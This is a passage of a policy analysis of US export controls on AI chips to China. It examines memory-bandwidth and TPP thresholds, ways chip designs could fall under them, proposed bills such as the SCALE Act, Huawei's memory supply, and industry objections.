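All three SRAM chips already exceed the TPP threshold of 4,800. The first Groq chip does 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 6,000. The Groq 3 does 1,200 trillion, based on Nvidia's figure of 9.6 quadrillion for a tray of eight. Even if only a tenth of the WSE-3's advertised speed is for dense calculations, its TPP is more than 40 times the threshold.

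The Groq 3 also exceeds the interconnect limit in the letters. A chip with so little memory has to work with many others, so Nvidia gave it 96 links with a combined bandwidth of 2,500 gigabytes per second, more than twice the limit of 1,100.

In August 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Nvidia planned to ship Groq-based chips, called LPUs, to China by the end of the year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, the report said the silicon was unchanged because it already complied with US export rules. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Denies Report it is Rolling Out China AI Chip By Year-End* adds that several customers had reportedly placed orders. Nvidia said it had no LPU sales in China and no China-specific LPU on its roadmap.

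The Groq 3's TPP of 9,600 suggests that it does need a licence. The Information's sources may have meant the January 2026 rule, under which BIS reviews applications case by case. The chip's TPP is less than half the rule's ceiling of 21,000, and it has little or no DRAM bandwidth to count. Because the same chip is on sale in the United States, Nvidia could also meet the condition that ties exports to American sales. The June 2026 text of the AI OVERWATCH Act would rule out a licence by making BIS refuse applications for new chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

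A designer could avoid the need for a licence by making an SRAM chip with the Groq 3's memory bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second but only a quarter of its calculating speed. The chip would have a TPP just under 2,400 and a die larger than 750 square millimetres. For one user of the 70-gigabyte model, reading the weights and calculating with them would each take about 0.47 milliseconds per token, so the chips could generate up to about 2,100 tokens per second, 37 times as fast as an H20. The designer would have to cut the links' bandwidth by more than half to meet the interconnect limit, but this would slow the chips only slightly because a single user's data is small.

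This estimate assumes that each chip holds different layers, so a token passes through the chips one after another and their bandwidths don't add up. A 31-billion-weight model at 8 bits could reach about 4,800 tokens per second on Groq 3 chips by the same method. Nvidia (2026) announced a measured speed of 3,400 tokens per second for a model of that size with a 100,000-token context. The estimate is fairly close if the test used 8-bit weights and no speculative decoding.

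This speed requires many chips. Storing the 70-gigabyte model takes 140, and the KV cache needs more. Each additional user with 8,000 tokens of context takes up 1.3 gigabytes, or nearly three chips' worth of SRAM, and a single 128,000-token conversation fills 42 chips. Power use also grows with the number of chips, and the 305 first-generation Groq chips needed for this model have a combined rating of about 66 kilowatts.

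BIS could close this gap by counting SRAM bandwidth as well, but nearly every processor has small, very fast SRAM caches, so the rule would need a minimum size. For example, it could count "bandwidth to all on-package SRAM, if its total capacity exceeds 200 megabytes". Some of AMD's server processors have more than a gigabyte of SRAM, so the rule would also have to exempt CPUs, as the AI OVERWATCH Act does. A designer could respond by making chips with 199 megabytes each, but the 70-gigabyte model would then need 352 of them.

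### Dividing the work between different chips

An SRAM chip can share the work with chips that have more memory. In Nvidia's system, ordinary GPUs handle prefill and the attention part of decode, which need a lot of memory for the KV caches. The SRAM-based LPUs handle the feed-forward parts of each layer, including the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia calls this division attention–FFN disaggregation. The two kinds of chip exchange intermediate results for every token.

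The same arrangement could make a card under the bandwidth limit much faster. The feed-forward layers take up about 56 of the Llama model's 70 gigabytes, and 113 chips with as much SRAM as the Groq 3 could hold them. One RTX 6000D would then read only about 14 gigabytes per token instead of 70, which takes 10 milliseconds. One user could get close to 100 tokens per second, before counting the hand-offs between chips, compared with 20 from the card alone and 57 from an H20.

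A smaller group of SRAM chips could speed up speculative decoding by running the draft model. Suppose an 8-gigabyte draft model makes eight guesses per pass, and the main model accepts each with 90 percent probability. An RTX 6000D running both models would read 134 gigabytes per pass and produce about 64 tokens per second. With the draft model on at least 16 SRAM chips, the card would read only the main model's 70 gigabytes and produce about 120 tokens per second. An H20 would speed up by the same proportion, so this narrows the gap between the two only if the H20's owner has no SRAM chips.

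These gains come with lower total output. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that moving work from GPUs to LPUs can make answers up to five times as fast but makes the whole system less efficient. GPUs alone are the better choice if slow answers are acceptable.

The more familiar division is between a prefill chip and a decode chip. Under a rule that requires a licence above either limit, a decode chip with fast HBM needs one because of its bandwidth, and a fast prefill chip needs one because of its TPP. The division therefore helps only a buyer who can get one of the two chips some other way.

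Chinese companies already own H20s, so such buyers exist. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS could license a prefill card with GDDR memory and a TPP of just under 21,000, almost nine times the H20's. In the earlier example of 32 users with 2,000-token prompts and 500-token answers, one H20 takes 39 seconds, including about 30 for prefill. If the licensed card did the prefill, the pair would take about 12 seconds, close to the H200's 11.8. Moving the caches between them over PCIe would add about 0.16 seconds.

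Nvidia announced a chip of this type, the Rubin CPX, in September 2025. It used GDDR7 and had far too much TPP to qualify for the lenient review. 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip* noted that the Rubin CPX was absent from Nvidia's main conference the following March, when the company promoted the Groq chips instead.

Changing the definition of memory bandwidth wouldn't close this route, because the prefill card's memory is slow. BIS would need to consider what the buyer will connect the card to. It could require applicants to name the other processors in the planned system, and BIS could then judge the combined performance. This might matter because, according to The Information, Nvidia had rewritten the software that splits work between GPUs and LPUs so that the LPUs could run alongside processors available in China.

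### Memory on the other side of a link

A chip can also read DRAM over its external links. Under note 1.a of the January 2026 rule, this traffic can count as interconnect bandwidth, which the rule doesn't limit.

The LPX rack already uses this layout. Each tray of eight LPUs can have up to 256 gigabytes of DRAM behind separate connecting chips and another 128 gigabytes attached to the host processor. The rack has 12 terabytes of ordinary DDR5, according to Nvidia. If the LPUs reach all of this DRAM through links that count as interconnect, each LPU's total DRAM bandwidth under the rule is zero.

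A designer could use the same layout to exceed the ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Suppose a chip has 6,499 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to its own HBM and links as fast as those on Nvidia's Rubin, which carry 1,800 gigabytes per second in each direction. It could read memory at 8,299 gigabytes per second, slightly faster than a B200, and still qualify for case-by-case review if its TPP were low enough. The buyer would need external memory that could supply data at the links' full speed, and the links would have little capacity left for traffic between processors.

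The route is much less useful under the test in the letters, because that test limits the sum of DRAM and link bandwidth. A chip with 1,399 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth has 300 GB/s left for links. If the links carry data equally in both directions, only 150 GB/s is available for reading, which raises the single-user speed by about 11 percent. Links that mostly carry data inward could provide nearly the full 300 GB/s, but the chip would still read at no more than 1,699 GB/s, or 42 percent of the H20's rate.

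BIS could close this route by deleting note 1.a, so that exporters would have to include every path to DRAM in the DRAM total. Exporters would then count some links in both totals, which would matter only if BIS also limited the sum of the two totals.

### Calculating inside or under the DRAM

All these approaches keep the DRAM and the processor separate. A designer can instead use processing in memory, which puts small processing units inside the DRAM, next to the cells that store the data. Patel and Singh consider this technique, used alongside existing processors, the most promising near-term response to the memory bottleneck. They cite figures for an older manufacturing generation, in which reading from separate DRAM takes roughly a thousand times as much energy as a calculation.

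Processing in memory helps decode because the weights never have to leave the memory. One feed-forward matrix in the 70-billion-weight Llama has 8,192 × 28,672 weights, or about 235 megabytes at 8 bits. A normal chip moves all of them to the processor for each token. With processing in memory, the processor sends in 8,192 numbers and gets 28,672 back, a total of about 74 kilobytes at 16 bits. This cuts traffic between the processor and the memory by a factor of about 3,200.

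A limit on "bandwidth between the IC and DRAM ICs" would then apply to the wrong connection. Samsung's HBM-PIM, a memory stack of this type from 2021, gave its internal processing units about four times the bandwidth of its external connections. In a new chip with the same ratio and an external DRAM bandwidth of 1,399 gigabytes per second, the internal units could read at about 5,600 gigabytes per second. That is enough to generate 80 tokens per second for one user, 40 percent more than an H20. The units would need only two operations per byte to keep up, adding about 90 to the chip's TPP.

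That low TPP also leaves the internal units with no spare calculating speed, so they can't take advantage of batching, and their total output stays at 80 tokens per second. An H20 exceeds this with only two users. The designer could add more processing units, but they would take up space that could otherwise store data, and manufacturers optimise DRAM for storage, not for fast logic. Prefill would still have to run on the main processor.

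Designers may find it easier to put the processing units under the memory than inside it. A stack of HBM sits on a base die, which manages the data going in and out. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes a shift to custom base dies with HBM4, the next generation, and lists "compute under memory" among the developments that follow. Makers of logic chips can produce base dies, so processing units built there could be faster than those inside the DRAM.

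The January definition applies differently depending on where the calculation happens. If a designer bonds DRAM directly onto the main processor, all the data passes between the processor and the DRAM, so the full bandwidth counts. If part of the calculation happens in the base die, an exporter could argue that the base die is a separate circuit and that only its connection to the main processor counts. If the processing units are on the DRAM die itself, the data they read doesn't pass between two circuits.

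BIS could avoid the problem by defining memory bandwidth as "the aggregate rate at which all processing units in the package can read data from DRAM cells", which would cover all three designs. A testing laboratory would have trouble checking this rate because it can't observe traffic inside a memory die. It would have to rely on design documents or work out the rate from how fast the chip performs a known calculation.

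### Which routes recover the most performance?

SRAM chips would rank far ahead on speed for one user, but few buyers could justify 140 chips for a 70-gigabyte model. The ranking below gives more weight to performance an ordinary operator could use, and to whether compliant products exist. It assumes that both 3A090 and the limits in the letters apply, except for the prefill card, which needs a licence under the January rule.

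| Rank | Route | Speed for one user, compared with an H20 | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Several compliant cards | About the same with three cards | About twice the price |
| 2 | SRAM chips with reduced TPP | Up to 37 times | At least 140 chips, and no known compliant product |
| 3 | Processing in memory | About 1.4 times | Low total output, and no known product for large models |
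| 4 | Licensed prefill card with an existing H20 | Same decode speed, much faster prefill | Needs a licence and an H20 |
| 5 | DRAM reached over links | About 0.4 times | The limit on the sum |
| 6 | One card with GDDR | 0.35 times | Slow answers |

Buying several cards comes first because it recovers speed whether the system serves one user or many, and needs no new technology. A bandwidth limit on each chip therefore works partly like a tax, which was roughly 100 percent at 2025 prices.

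The second and third places could change quickly. A company that already makes SRAM chips could produce a version with less computing speed, and its customers could combine fewer of them with ordinary cards. Processing in memory would move up if manufacturers put enough computing speed into the base die to serve larger batches, though enough added TPP would bring the chip back under 3A090.

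## Where should the line be set, and what are the objections?

A limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second is 10 percent below the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's first A100, sold in 2020, and about 93 percent below that of its newest chip. It is less than half the bandwidth of Huawei's leading AI chip. The right level depends on whether officials want to keep Chinese buyers a certain distance behind American ones or let them buy chips only slightly better than those Chinese companies can make. Legislators have proposed limits of both kinds, as well as a cap on China's total computing power.

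### How quickly a fixed limit ages

The table compares the two existing limits with the advertised bandwidth of Nvidia's main data-centre chips.

| Chip | First sold | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,400 as a share of it | 6,500 as a share of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100, 40 GB | 2020 | 1,555 | 90% | 418% |
| A100, 80 GB | 2020 | 2,039 | 69% | 319% |
| H100 | 2022 | 3,350 | 42% | 194% |
| H200 | 2024 | 4,800 | 29% | 135% |
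| B200 | 2024 | 8,000 | 18% | 81% |
| B300 | 2025 | 8,000 | 18% | 81% |
| Rubin | 2026 | Over 19,000 | About 7% | About a third |

Bandwidth has grown about twelvefold in a little over six years, doubling roughly every 1.7 years. That is about twice the long-run pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. AMD's chips have followed a similar path, from 5,300 gigabytes per second in 2023 to 8,000 in 2025, and AMD has announced 19,600 for the next generation.

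Memory bandwidth grows in steps. The B300 has no more bandwidth than the B200, while Rubin, which uses a new generation of HBM, has more than twice as much as either. A limit that rose by a fixed percentage each year would be too loose in some years and too strict in others.

BIS has never explained why it chose 1,400. The number may come from the A100, the reference point for the 2022 controls, since it is almost exactly 90 percent of the first A100's bandwidth. In January 2026 BIS set a ceiling of 6,500, which was then 81 percent of the bandwidth of Nvidia's fastest chip. That share fell to about a third within the year.

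Both limits have thus become stricter relative to American chips, though no one decided to tighten them. But buyers can now do more with a compliant chip, because models need fewer bytes per token.

### Who can change a number in a statute?

BIS can change the limit in its letters or in the January rule at any time. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make that harder. Under the U.S. Senate version, BIS could not revise the technical limits until 24 months after the Commerce Department delivers its AI strategy to Congress. A revision could not harm national security, and at least 30 days before it took effect, the department would have to consult two congressional committees and send them an updated strategy. A majority of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, where several departments settle disputes over licences, would also have to approve the revision, so the other departments could outvote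 Commerce.

The GAIN AI Act reportedly set a simpler wait of 36 months after enactment before BIS could revise the numbers. If Congress had passed it in December 2025, the earliest revision would have been in December 2028. At the pace since 2020, the fastest American chip would become about 3.4 times as fast in that time.

The waiting period in the AI OVERWATCH Act would mostly delay looser limits. The bill also covers any chip that BIS classifies under 3A090, and it doesn't freeze that entry, so BIS could add a lower bandwidth limit to 3A090 at any time and the Act would cover the chips affected. BIS would have to wait to raise the limit of 1,400.

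### A threshold that follows Chinese chips

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, proposed a different reference point in a letter to the Commerce Secretary (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). His "rolling technical threshold" would let American companies export chips that are at most marginally better than the best chip China makes at commercial scale. The threshold would use TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. AI Frontiers' analysis of the HBM controls likewise recommends basing limits on what China can make in quantity.

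Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SCALE Act* (2026), in April 2026. It sets the limit at no more than 110 percent of the performance of the most capable Chinese chip in volume production. A chip counts only if a company from China or another country of concern designed it, it is made in China, and enough are produced to meet a quarter of those countries' demand. The Commerce Department would update the limit every year, but could normally only raise it. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

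The outcome would depend mostly on Huawei. The table gives the bandwidth of its Ascend 910C and of the chips it announced in September 2025. McGuire reports that the 910C's TPP is 80 percent of an H100's. The TPP figures for the other chips are calculated from Huawei's announced speeds.

| Huawei chip | Release | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910C | On sale in 2025 | 3,200 | About 12,700 |
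| Ascend 950PR | Planned for early 2026 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Planned for late 2026 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960 | Planned for late 2027 | 9,600 | 16,000 |
| Ascend 970 | Planned for late 2028 | 14,400 | 32,000 |

Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. Splitting the work between chips in this way makes a limit on either measure alone easy to avoid. Even the 950PR's announced bandwidth is above 1,400 gigabytes per second.

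If the 910C set the rolling threshold, the limits would be 3,520 GB/s of bandwidth and a TPP of about 13,900. An H100 would exceed only the TPP limit, and an H20 would exceed only the bandwidth limit. Once the Ascend 960 qualified, the limits would rise to 10,560 GB/s and a TPP of 17,600, and an H200 would be within both.

The rule against lowering a limit could allow chips well above the intended 10 percent margin. Suppose the 910C set the first limits and officials later judged the 950DT more capable. The bandwidth limit would rise to 4,400, but the TPP limit would stay at 13,900. An American company could then sell a chip that comes close to an H200, with 38 percent more bandwidth than the 910C and 74 percent more TPP than the 950DT.

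In the near term, though, the bill would probably work as a ban. If no Chinese chip meets the production test, BIS must deny every application. McGuire cites a Commerce Department estimate of 200,000 Chinese AI chips in 2025, and people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected 300,000 to 400,000. Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s by April of that year, so even 400,000 Chinese chips would have met less than a quarter of the combined demand for those chips and H20s. The bill also excludes chips made abroad, such as those using the nearly three million Ascend dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A ban would conflict with one of the bill's stated policies, to crowd Chinese suppliers out of their home market with American hardware.

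The bill's memory test has two further problems. First, it applies only to hardware that BIS classifies under 3A090 and related entries, unless the Commerce Secretary adds more. Chips like the H20 fall outside those entries, so the bill would leave open the gap that a memory test is supposed to close. Second, the bill calls the measure "memory capacity bandwidth", while the sponsor's summary, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), calls it "memory capacity". With the 910C as the reference, an H20 would exceed a bandwidth limit but not a capacity limit, since it has 96 gigabytes and the 910C has 128.

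In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo also wants a sliding scale, but his follows American technology. He suggests treating Nvidia's Rubin generation, or even the later Feynman, as the cutting edge, so Blackwell chips with 8,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would no longer count. Moolenaar's letter rejects this kind of rule because it would let Chinese companies' computing power rise as fast as American chips improve. Triolo also recommends lifting all controls on memory, but he means those on memory makers and their equipment. He doesn't discuss a bandwidth limit for finished chips.

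### How much memory can Huawei get?

Huawei can reach the bandwidths it has announced only if it has enough HBM. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that Huawei mainly used stockpiled HBM from Samsung. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, was producing HBM2, a generation that South Korean companies first made in 2016. CXMT was reportedly skipping a generation to develop HBM3, which would put it three to four years behind the leaders.

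The article estimates that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for around 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. The calculation assumes eight stacks per chip and that 70 percent of finished chips work. It gives 600,000 only if "dies" means complete stacks, each of which contains eight or more dies. If the estimate refers to individual dies, China could equip fewer than 80,000 chips.

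The figures for the stockpile are also uncertain. AI Frontiers counts 13 million Samsung stacks and calculates that they could supply 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. That assumes no failures, and at the same 70 percent success rate the number would be about 1.1 million. But McGuire cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei to between 200,000 and 300,000 finished chips in 2025. A company with memory for a million chips would not run short at 300,000, so either much of the stockpile belonged to other companies or had already gone into earlier chips, or one of the estimates is wrong.

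An official setting a rolling threshold would have to choose between such estimates and decide whether a Chinese chip with Korean memory counts. The SCALE Act requires the hardware to be "physically fabricated" in China but doesn't mention imported components. Eight HBM2 stacks provide at most about 2,460 gigabytes per second, and eight HBM3 stacks about 6,550. If only chips with Chinese memory counted, the bandwidth limit could jump from about 2,700 to 7,200 gigabytes per second once CXMT made enough HBM3 and Huawei had a processor that could use it.

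### Limiting the total instead

A limit on each chip doesn't stop a buyer from getting more chips, such as three RTX 6000Ds in place of one H20. In his letter, Moolenaar warns of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and proposes keeping China's total computing power below 10 percent of the American total. The SCALE Act lowers the cap to 5 percent and applies it to each measure separately. China's total would include Chinese-made chips, imports, and chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Above the cap, BIS would deny further licences by default.

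The choice of measure would matter far more for such a cap than whether it was set at 5 or 10 percent. McGuire assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, of which 80 percent were Blackwells and the rest older Hoppers. If all the Blackwells were B200s and all the Hoppers H200s, the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies ordered would equal about 2 percent of that output by TPP but about 16 percent by memory bandwidth. The order would therefore fit well under a 5 percent cap measured by TPP, but would be about three times the cap if it were measured by memory bandwidth.

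A cap on total bandwidth would remove the reason to split one fast chip into several slower ones, since the total stays the same. But enforcing it would require counting chips, which smuggling makes harder. According to Faisal, Jensen Huang acknowledged at the December 2026 Senate hearing that smugglers bring computers with Nvidia chips into China. The American total is also unclear. Moolenaar wrote in his letter that US companies were deploying about 14 million AI chips in 2025, although Nvidia, the largest maker, expected to produce only four to five million.

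The cap in BIS's January rule is no substitute, because each chip model gets its own allowance and the rule sets no overall maximum.

### Would buyers turn to Huawei?

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will buy Chinese ones, and that those sales will fund better Chinese chips. Triolo writes that the controls have sped up China's development of its own alternatives. He reports that Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks want to sell China less advanced chips so that its developers keep using American technology.

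McGuire replies that Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. He forecasts that, even on very generous assumptions about its factories, Huawei's output of computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. He also expects Nvidia's best chip to have 17 times the TPP of Huawei's best by late 2027, up from about 5 times in 2025. Moolenaar's letter adds that Huawei's chips are low quality, citing a Financial Times report that DeepSeek failed to train its latest model on them because of persistent technical issues.

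This reply is strong for the next year or two. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, blocking H20 exports won't increase its sales. Allowing exports also doesn't guarantee that Chinese companies will buy American chips, since Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them again.

The reply is weaker for memory bandwidth than for TPP. The 950DT's announced bandwidth is about a fifth of Rubin's, but its TPP is only 6 percent. McGuire himself expects the Ascend 960 to overtake the H200 on both measures at the end of 2027. Whether Huawei can mass-produce the 960 depends largely on HBM, so a bandwidth limit on finished chips will be more useful if the controls on HBM and HBM-making equipment remain effective. According to AI Frontiers, CXMT probably has enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027 and would then struggle to expand.

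### Chasing products and ignoring their use

The United States set new limits four times between October 2022 and January 2026, and Nvidia designed new chips to fit under the first three. As early as 2024, *Whack-a-Chip* criticised this as a whack-a-mole approach that ignores what buyers do with the models they train.

The main evidence in *Whack-a-Chip* is Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent says in its documentation that it trained the model on H20s. *Whack-a-Chip* concludes that better software can overcome hardware thresholds, but it also credits the H20's large memory, which let Tencent avoid a common workaround for training with too little memory. The case therefore supports adding memory to the controls at least as much as it supports giving up on hardware limits. The paper shows that H20s can train a leading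 model, but not how much the restrictions cost Tencent, because it doesn't compare Tencent's costs with those of training on H100s.

As an alternative, the paper suggests that the government identify harmful uses of AI and maintain benchmarks for them. Officials would then train models on restricted hardware to learn how capable a foreign laboratory's models could be. This could help BIS choose a threshold, but an exporter couldn't use it to tell whether a chip needs a licence.

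Controlling chips by their use is also difficult because the same model can have civilian and military uses. *Whack-a-Chip* gives the example of software that finds illegal fishing boats and could just as well find warships. BIS already has rules on military end users, and the January rule requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers. Those checks depend on what a buyer reports after the chips have left the country, whereas a laboratory can test a chip's specifications before shipment.

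### Ordinary commercial inference

Most inference has nothing to do with weapons or with building new models. Triolo points out that China's official plans emphasise spreading AI through the economy, with a goal of 90 percent integration by 2030. He argues that Chinese officials see the controls as an attempt to slow the country's growth. A limit on memory bandwidth is more open to this criticism than a limit on TPP, because it directly restricts how fast finished models run.

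Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, gave the usual reply in a letter to the Commerce Department days before the H20 restriction became public. It argued that fast inference is also critical for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and giving models more time to reason. The measurements of rollouts support this. However, the group's claim that the H20 is significantly more powerful than the H100 for inference holds only for small batches.

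A bandwidth limit would slow long reasoning and rollouts the most. It would also make many ordinary services more expensive, because Chinese companies often serve mixture-of-experts models, which stay limited by bandwidth even in large batches. Regulators can't separate these uses by looking at a chip.

### Lost revenue and what industry has said

The revenue argument comes mainly from opponents of the GAIN AI Act, most of whom were attacking the priority it gives American buyers. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) objects that American customers could take over a foreign buyer's order, and that companies might give up the Chinese market to avoid this. The paper doesn't mention the bandwidth test.

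Neuffer (2025), the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, tells congressional leaders that the bill would "freeze already outdated" performance thresholds for advanced compute and memory chips, but he doesn't say which thresholds. He also objects that the bill would cover chips for gaming consoles. The bandwidth test would not cover them, since Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro has a bandwidth of only 576 gigabytes per second. However, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* describes a version of the bill in which a TPP of 2,400 was enough by itself for a chip to be covered, and the console's advertised 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second give exactly that figure.

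CSIS's *GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* objects that the bill would restrict older chips made to comply with earlier rules, apparently with the H20 as its example. Only the bandwidth test covers the H20, so this is in effect an objection to that test, although the article never mentions the test. Nvidia and AMD don't seem to have commented publicly on the bandwidth test itself.

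Neuffer and CSIS both warn that lost sales mean less money for research. According to McGuire, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still sells less advanced chips there.

How much a restriction costs the seller depends on whether it has other customers. McGuire writes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand. If so, Nvidia can sell to someone else any chip it doesn't sell to China. CSIS quotes a White House official who said in July 2025 that there was no shortage. For chips with HBM, later evidence favours McGuire. AI Frontiers reports that DRAM costs rose by an estimated 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, largely because AI companies wanted so much HBM.

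That doesn't help with chips already built for one market, as Nvidia's expected charge of up to $5.5 billion for the H20 showed. Advance notice would reduce such losses, but it would also give Chinese companies time to stockpile, as they did with HBM in late 2024. A threshold with a published schedule for changes might be a reasonable compromise, because designers could plan for it years ahead and buyers would gain less from stockpiling at the last minute.
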